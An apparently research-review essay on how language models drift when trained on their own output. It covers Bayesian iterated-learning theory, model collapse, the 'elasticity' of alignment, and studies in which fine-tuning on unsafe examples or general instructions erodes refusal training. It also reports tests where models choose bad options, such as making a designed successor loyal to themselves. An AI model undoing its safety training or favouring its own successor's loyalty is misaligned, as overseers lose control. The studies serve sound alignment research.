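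In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for probabilities that contradict each other, such as 60% for one outcome and 50% for the only alternative. When they asked about related events in separate chats, models violated the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Most chains also use a fresh chat at each step. A model might still have a stable prior for the one question a chain repeats, but that prior may not fit its answers to a related question.

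Filbry and colleagues then tested updating directly. The models had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, and the prompt gave them the prior and all the relevant probabilities. When the models didn't reason step by step, their probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, the probability they gave the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the correct probabilities. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write and run code to come that close.

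Capability seems to help even without reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently. But the theorem on convergence to the prior requires a learner to sample from its posterior as well as calculate it correctly. A model that calculates a 60% probability for L1 and then always answers "L1" is maximising instead of sampling.

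Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply, as Griffiths and Kalish did for people, that a Bayesian model need not describe what happens inside the learner. Cheng and colleagues explicitly use it only to summarise behaviour. The proof supports this reply because it uses only the probabilities with which learners respond to data. Guo and colleagues cite work in which non-Bayesian learners produced qualitatively similar dynamics.

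Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, show that a language model's behaviour may not fully reflect the information it represents internally. Their models recommended one of three flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. An untuned Gemma 2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as expected by chance. Training on users' actual choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, raised it to 84%. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, but the model trained on users' choices made less use of them in its recommendations.

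The weakness of the behavioural reply is that almost any set of answers to a prompt without evidence can be described as a prior. The description is useful when a single prior predicts how answers change with the amount of data, as it did for people learning categories. For GPT-4 and the genes, the prior predicted these changes only slightly better than assuming no preference. The theorem is therefore a good source of predictions about language models, but the predictions need to be checked for each model and task.

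### Does tuning become part of the prior?

Suppose a tuned model that refuses dangerous requests writes the first text in a chain. If every generation restarts from the base model, the refusals exist only in the text, and the chain should drift, perhaps very slowly, towards the base model's refusal rate. If every generation restarts from the tuned model, refusing is part of the prior and should survive even when the text contains no refusals. Perez and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning changes a model's attractors fits this distinction.

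Some researchers believe that tuning mainly changes the style and format of a model's output and leaves what the model learned in pretraining largely intact. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, further training might undo the tuning even in a chain that starts from the tuned model.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that models are "elastic" and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. A small amount of new data worsens the compression of each older data set at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the tuning data, the fit to the tuning data should deteriorate roughly a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to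 two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected text from each. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' text, and earlier versions on later versions' text. Training on the earlier versions' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three data sets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The comparison is also flawed because the two directions use different texts, and the earlier versions' text may simply be easier to predict.

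In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but became unsafe faster at first, before the decline slowed. A second task, writing positive film reviews, gave the same pattern. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining.

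*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it cites Ji and colleagues as having found that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust than fine-tuned behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained models in the second stage on the opposite of the first, so some reversal was to be expected, and they acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and tuning.

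In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models to give harmful answers and then switched to benign ones. The harmful behaviour also disappeared within a few training steps, so recently learned behaviour seems easy to reverse whether it is good or bad. They also trained some safe models on general instructions unrelated to safety, which is closer to ordinary self-training. Safety still declined, and faster in models that had learned it from a narrow set of examples, such as one fixed refusal template.

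But the reversal was not complete. Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had returned to roughly its original level and repeated the first stage of training. The longer a model had originally spent in that stage, the faster it relearned the behaviour. Two models that behave alike can therefore still have different priors in the sense relevant to retraining. Ji and colleagues' theory does not account for this lasting effect of earlier training, and a developer who monitors only a model's output would miss it.

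*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a pretrained model's prior can include values. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI. The models chose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successor, where the bad option might be to make it loyal to them. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

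Both models then received the same instruction tuning. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first chose the bad option 34% of the time and the second 9%, so tuning did not erase the difference between the base models. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted after further training on harmless material, which is evidence against a general pull towards older behaviour. The tests were simple two-option questions and the tuning data mostly concerned other risks, so more targeted tuning might have reduced the difference.

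Pretraining on documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after tuning, this model made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. When documents about well-behaved AI were added only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many, the model made 15.2% bad choices after tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Neither a theory based only on the amount of data nor an exact Bayesian update in which the order of the evidence makes no difference would predict this.

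The content of the further training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a study of how later training weakens compassion towards animals, describes experiments in which training on code damaged safety less than training on general chat did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes most of the reversal to examples that differ sharply from what the tuned model would have written. By contrast, when a model trains on its own unfiltered output, sampled at a temperature of 1, the first updates cancel out on average because the model already gives each answer the probability with which it appears. A tuned model that trains on its own text should therefore move little towards its pretrained behaviour at first, whereas a base model has much to learn from the same text.

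## Whether retrained models drift as the theory predicts

Self-training changes a model's weights by gradient descent. Telephone games don't change the weights, and the convergence theorem describes learners that follow Bayes' rule exactly. Guo and colleagues tested the theory on self-training by retraining a language model in every generation of each chain.

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two base models from 2023 with about 7 billion weights each. In each generation, the latest model continued 50,000 prompts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and a new copy of the original base model then trained on the results for three passes. The starting text came from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The chains lasted ten generations, and each condition had five runs.

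The researchers derived five predictions from work on cultural evolution, and they consider all five confirmed. The table shows what happened to LLaMA-2-7B when every passage went on to the next generation.

| Prediction | Result after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its entropy, the most common quarter 88% |
| Irregular forms become regular | The regularity score rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, 0.48 to 0.70 in German and 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish |
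| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
| The match between meaning and form first improves, then declines | Systematicity rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| The distribution of word frequencies narrows | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Mistral-7B changed in the same ways, mostly a little more slowly.

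### Did the chains return to the prior?

If the base model is a sampler, a reset chain should end up producing the kind of text the base model writes on its own. Guo and colleagues interpret the state at generation 10 as the model's implicit prior over language. But in the procedure they describe, the untrained copy of the base model writes the text for generation 1, so the scores for that generation come close to measuring the prior directly.

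| Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Regularity of English verbs | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Zipf exponent | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Words in active use | 31,204 | 26,831 | 14,209 |

The base model started out close to human text, as expected after pretraining, and the chain then moved away from both the base model and human text. By the last generation, the models were writing "goed" for "went" and "swimmed" for "swam". A base model sees "went" far more often than "goed" in pretraining, so it can hardly be biased toward these forms on its own. The chain seems to have exaggerated a slight bias toward regular forms, which learners that sample from their posterior would not do.

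The sampling settings are one likely cause. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling, which at each step excluded the least likely words, together holding about 5% of the probability. Both settings favour common choices, however large the sample is. By generation 10, regularity reached 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.81 at a temperature of 1.

Guo and colleagues treat a lower temperature as a tighter bottleneck that speeds up convergence. In the Bayesian theory, however, a lower temperature can change the end point for samplers, while a tighter bottleneck does not. The chains had not settled after ten generations, so the results can't distinguish faster convergence from a different end point. English regularity was still rising by 0.023 per generation between generations 7 and 10, almost as fast as the 0.025 just before. A chain at a temperature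 of 1 without nucleus sampling would be a cleaner test.

The chains lost much of the influence of their first text. In one condition, that text came from an artificial grammar with 12 sentence patterns and no irregular forms. Its systematicity was 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the natural text, but after ten generations the two conditions scored 0.33 and 0.31. In the terms Perez and colleagues use for attractors, less than a fifth of the initial gap remained. This is good evidence that the end point does not depend on the first text, but not that the end point is the prior.

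### Rare words and rare constructions

Some of the other results fit the lost-information account just as well. Guo and colleagues argue that constructions that depend on context, such as clefts ("It was Mary who called") and rhetorical questions, disappear early because language models are better at grammar than at using language for a purpose. But a construction's frequency predicted how long it survived, with a correlation of 0.73, and the five that disappeared soonest were all of kinds that are uncommon in ordinary text. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally frequent constructions.

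The comparison with people is also weaker than it appears. Guo and colleagues report that the loss of rare forms closely follows a curve from an earlier study of human regularisation, but their R² of 0.94 measures how well a straight line fits the models' results after a logarithmic transformation, not how well the human curve predicts them. The slopes are similar, at −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people. Guo and colleagues also compare the fit to the prior that Reali and Griffiths estimated for invented words, but that prior is so weak that it barely differs from random copying.

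The Zipf exponent is a poor measure of lost rare words. It describes how quickly frequency falls from the most common word to the less common ones:

frequency of the word at rank r ∝ r^(−α)

A lower α means a flatter curve. With an α of 1.07, the most common word appears about 1,600 times as often as the thousandth, and with 0.82 only about 290 times as often. Together, the fitted curves and vocabulary sizes imply that words outside the top thousand rose from 23% of the text to 45%, whereas a loop that favours common words should reduce their share.

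The vocabulary count is better evidence than the exponent. The number of words in use halved, from 28,412 to 14,209, so many rare words disappeared. The exponent shows only that the remaining words became more equal in frequency, which the theory does not obviously predict.

### A rise and then a fall

Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall in systematicity their most important result, because a general loss of information should only lower it. They measured systematicity by comparing many pairs of sentences, and the score is high when pairs with similar meanings tend to have similar grammatical patterns. For example, two sentences about giving have similar meanings, because each has a giver, a gift and a recipient, and they often share a grammatical pattern too.

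The initial rise could simply mean that the models removed inconsistencies from human text. The artificial grammar was meant to rule this out, since its text had no inconsistencies. But with that text, systematicity rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before it fell. Individual runs with natural text ended anywhere between 0.29 and 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 is small compared with the differences between runs. Mistral-7B's score with the artificial text also peaked in generation 3, at 0.53, which is slight evidence that the rise is real.

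A rise followed by a fall also appears outside theories about communication. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) found one in the accuracy of models that learn from their own predictions. In self-distillation, a model trains on labelled examples, its predictions replace the labels, and a new model trains on the same examples with the new labels. The mathematical version uses the same learner and the same preference for smooth functions in every round, so it is a reset chain.

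The learner chooses the smoothest function that fits the labels to within a set tolerance. One can split the labels into components, each with a number d that is larger for smoother patterns. In every round, the learner multiplies each component by:

d / (c + d)

Here c measures how strongly the learner favours smoothness in that round. Suppose c stays at 1, and d is 10 for a smooth component and 1 for a rough one. Each round, the learner keeps 91% of the smooth component and 50% of the rough one. After five rounds, 62% of the smooth component and 3% of the rough one remain. The early rounds mostly remove noise, so predictions can improve. Later rounds also remove real patterns, and eventually only the zero function is left.

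In the chain that Mobahi and colleagues analysed, each learner is a maximiser. It chooses a function by its fit and smoothness, which is equivalent to picking the most probable function under a prior that peaks at zero, and the chain ends exactly at that peak. No step involves drawing samples, so sampling loss cannot be the cause. Mobahi and colleagues also trained image classifiers for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then fell, as the theory predicts.

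Guo and colleagues' models may have gone through something similar. A preference for regular patterns could make the text more systematic at first and then, with further repetition, remove necessary distinctions. The experiment with a filter better tests whether communication matters.

### Filtering for useful text

In two further conditions, Guo and colleagues passed on only 70% of the text. In one, they chose passages at random. In the other, they used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

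| Systematicity of LLaMA-2-7B's text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| No filter, artificial grammar | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the benefit of the quality filter does not come from passing on less text. This agrees with the laboratory experiments in which communication kept languages from losing distinctions. But the models still drifted with the quality filter. Systematicity peaked at 0.51 in generation 5 and then slowly declined, English verbs became more regular, and the vocabulary shrank by about a fifth.

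Systematicity still ended at 0.47 when Guo and colleagues replaced the larger judge with Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model from another family. The judge's size therefore matters less than one might suspect, given that a larger judge could pass its abilities on to a smaller model. But both judges had learned from human text and never trained on the chain's output, so they added outside information in every generation.

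The filter may also have worked by favouring ordinary, well-written text rather than text that communicates well. A third filter that selected passages for their resemblance to human writing, without testing understanding, could distinguish between these explanations.

Guo and colleagues suggest that quality filtering explains why Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, does not degrade the way plain self-training does. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they did not measure the models' values. They used two base models, both several years old, that had no safety training to lose. They also describe the resemblance to Bayesian learning as loose.

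### When the weights carry over

Guo and colleagues restarted the model each round, which kept the prior fixed. When the weights carry over instead, the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next.

Suppose a Bayesian learner gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h). It writes data d according to its own predictions, then updates on d as if someone else had written them. Averaged over everything it might write, its new belief in h is:

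Σ_d P(d) × P(h | d) = Σ_d P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

Both steps also appear in the proof of the convergence theorem. Here they show that the learner's belief is a martingale.

A single run can still change a great deal. Let A be a behaviour that developers have trained, such as refusing dangerous requests, and B the alternative. The learner believes in A with a probability of 0.9, produces one output per round, and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the output fits A, its belief rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. If the output fits B, its belief falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The learner produces an output that fits A 82% of the time, so the average is:

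0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9

The next round starts from 0.988 or 0.5, and the learner counts whatever it writes as further evidence.

| Round | Average belief in A | Runs at least 95% sure of A | Runs at least 95% sure of B | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 89.3% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 89.9% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

The belief keeps changing with new outputs until it reaches 0 or 1. As in the chains that lose either "sofa" or "couch", its average across runs stays constant, so nine runs in ten settle permanently on the trained behaviour and one in ten settles on the alternative.

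In a reset chain of samplers with the same numbers, 90% of generations also follow A in the long run, but no run locks in. The chain switches to B after 6% of the generations that follow A, and back to A after 55% of those that follow B. It stays on A for about 16 generations on average and on B for fewer than two. An audit of one late generation across many runs would find 10% following B in either kind of chain. Most of those runs would soon return to A without help in the reset chain, but not in the carried-over chain.

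The first data also have a lasting effect when the weights carry over. Suppose the learner first sees one outside example of B, which lowers its belief in A to 0.5. The effect fades within a few generations in the reset chain, but half of all runs in the carried-over chain now end at B.

### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the general result in 1949. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) uses it to interpret Bayesian uncertainty: a statistician is unsure about a quantity only because some of the data are missing. The statistician can fill in the missing data from the model's own predictions, updating the model after each simulated observation, until the estimate settles. Over many repetitions, the final estimates have the same distribution as the statistician's belief before the simulation began.

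They illustrate this with ten observations from a bell curve whose true average is 2. With a prior centred on 0, these observations give an estimated average of 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Each run then adds 1,000 simulated observations. The estimate moves around at first, then settles as its uncertainty shrinks, reaching a different final value in each run. These final values closely match the bell curve of the initial estimate, centred on 1.84. They do not move towards the true average of 2 because the simulated observations add no information about it.

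Intuitively, Doob's result holds because the learner's outputs have the same probabilities as if someone had picked a hypothesis at the start, according to the learner's initial beliefs, and generated all the data from it. The learner would then gradually discover which hypothesis it was. In self-training nobody picks a hypothesis, but the learner still settles on one through its successive outputs.

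Fong and colleagues deliberately fill in missing data and never treat the filled-in values as real observations. A learner that trains on its own samples mistakes them for new evidence about the world. Someone who knew where the samples came from would not update on them at all.

*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the result to Doob and explains that the standard form of the argument requires exchangeable data, meaning data whose order does not affect their probability. The order of training does matter for neural networks, as the experiments on pretraining with documents about AI showed, so the derivation is a starting point for predictions about them rather than a proof.

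### What it means to lock in a hypothesis

A learner that has settled on one hypothesis can still vary what it writes, because the hypothesis itself may allow variety. For example, a learner choosing between "sofa" and "couch" might start with a belief worth six examples of "sofa" and four of "couch". It adds each new word it produces to its count and never discards the old ones. In the long run, its frequency of "sofa" settles at a fixed value that differs between runs, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Neither word disappears, whereas a learner that copies only the latest batch eventually loses one of them.

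Two models that refuse 90% of dangerous requests could change differently when trained on their own output. One may assign all its probability to 90% being the right refusal rate, in which case training would leave the rate almost unchanged. The other may assign 90% probability to a rule of always refusing and 10% to a rule of never refusing. Separate training runs starting from this second model would split into those that always refuse and those that never do. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish the two models, but repeated answers within one conversation might, because the second model would tend to keep refusing or keep complying, depending on its first answer.

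The average stays constant only if the learner trains on a fair sample of its output. If the learner in the example with A and B samples its behaviour at a temperature of 0.5, the share of runs that lock in A rises from 90% to 94%. If it had started with a belief of 0.1 in A, the same temperature would lower the share from 10% to 6%, because a temperature below 1 favours whichever behaviour is already more likely.

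If a filter discards half of the outputs that fit B, and the learner does not allow for this, 97% of the runs lock in A. Discarding half of the outputs that fit A would favour B in the same way. Small filtering errors matter more here than in a reset chain, because each round starts from the belief that earlier errors helped to produce.

Outside data help most when they arrive early, because a run that has settled on B collects further evidence for B in most rounds. After 100 rounds, bringing its belief back to 50% would typically take about 80 outside examples of A, with none of B. A real network may be easier to correct, since a few training steps could reverse recently learned behaviour in the alignment experiments.

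### Keeping old data or replacing them

A Bayesian learner never forgets the data it has seen, but a network trained only on its latest output may forget earlier data. The master's thesis *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) compares the two cases in simple statistical models.

In one of them, a model learns to predict an answer from d numbers. In each round it answers T new questions, random noise with variance σ² is added, and a new model is fitted to the results. If each batch replaces the last, the expected error after n rounds is:

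n × σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

When a model estimates 10 numbers from 100 questions per round and trains only on the latest batch, its expected error grows by 11% of the noise variance every round. If it trains on all the batches so far, the expected error stays below 18% of the noise variance, however many rounds there are. The estimates are then martingales that settle at a random value, much like those of a Bayesian learner whose beliefs carry over from one round to the next.

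Ott also studies models that repeatedly fit a bell curve to their own samples. When new samples replace the old ones, the spread shrinks to zero unless the number of samples M_t grows quickly enough for the sum of 1/M_t over all rounds t to stay finite. Sample sizes that grow like t × log(t) don't meet this condition, because the sum still grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Ott presents these sizes as safe, but by Ott's own theorem such a chain also collapses, and 2,000 simulated rounds were too few to show it. When the model keeps all its samples, even 20 per round preserve 92% of the original variance on average.

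These results suggest that some of the worst forecasts depend on throwing old data away. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that catastrophic collapse is often an artefact of unrealistic training in which new data replace old. Keeping the old data stops the drift, but at a random point in each run, which may already be some distance from the original behaviour.

The thesis takes its title from "context collapse", Ott's term for text that degrades within one long response. In Ott's example, a small DeepSeek model began answering a word problem about a house sale sensibly but ended in nonsense. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the example is not evidence about how retraining changes a model.

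### Language that survives carried-over training

Carrying weights over can preserve what a model learned earlier if the training procedure helps. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) studied two small networks. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both first learned from human translations, then trained together, scored only on the quality of the German.

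Nothing rewarded good English, and it soon became garbled. One description of a picture became "a man thththththth" followed by fragments. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Joint training | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Joint training plus continued practice on human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 |
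| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

In each round of seeded iterated learning, a copy of the current model (the student) becomes the teacher. The teacher trains on the German task for 4,000 steps and then translates sentences. The student imitates these translations for only 200 steps, and the result is the next round's student. This short imitation phase is the bottleneck. In most rounds, the student's English was more regular than its teacher's, which suggests that the student learned the teacher's useful patterns before its odd ones.

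The effect depended on repeating the procedure. When Lu and colleagues stopped it and returned to ordinary joint training, the English immediately began to deteriorate. In a simpler game, they also trained students to imitate their teachers' full probabilities, which carry more information than a single best answer. Longer imitation then made the language worse, as one would expect if a looser bottleneck lets through more of the teacher's drift.

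Lu and colleagues considered restarting each student from the pretrained model, because Griffiths and Kalish's theorem implies that a reset chain returns to the learner's prior. In practice, progress on the German task soon stopped. They also cite Chazelle and Wang's result that gradually lengthening the training sessions can preserve the first language, but warn that longer sessions may cause real networks to overfit. By contrast, restarting PaLM 2 did little harm when Singh and colleagues trained it on its own correct solutions, so the effect of a restart seems to depend on the task.

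After seeded iterated learning, the models' English still differed somewhat from human English, though its fluency hid some of the drift. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), identifies the method's weakness as a poorer fit to human text and adds training on human translations to correct it.

### Carried-over values

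Studies from 2026 have carried weights over and measured something closer to values, but none of those described here tests the prediction about locking in. In Roe and colleagues' study, planted traits grew mainly when the weights carried over, but the training method always preferred the latest model's responses, which pushed the model in one direction. Training on a fair sample of a model's own output has no such push, so the study shows that carried-over training can accumulate a bias but doesn't show that self-training must create one.

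Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that selected prompts eroded safety and random ones did not. This is compatible with the derivation, in which the average moves only if something selects or distorts the data. The support is weak, since a model that learned very little from random prompts would behave the same way.

Testing the derivation directly would require many runs from the same tuned model, each training on unfiltered output at a temperature of 1, with its weights carried over. The average refusal rate should then stay roughly constant while the rates of individual runs spread apart. A single run, or an average over a few, could easily miss the runs that lose the trained behaviour. If the model starts with a 99% probability of that behaviour, there is a 95% chance that none of five runs will lose it.
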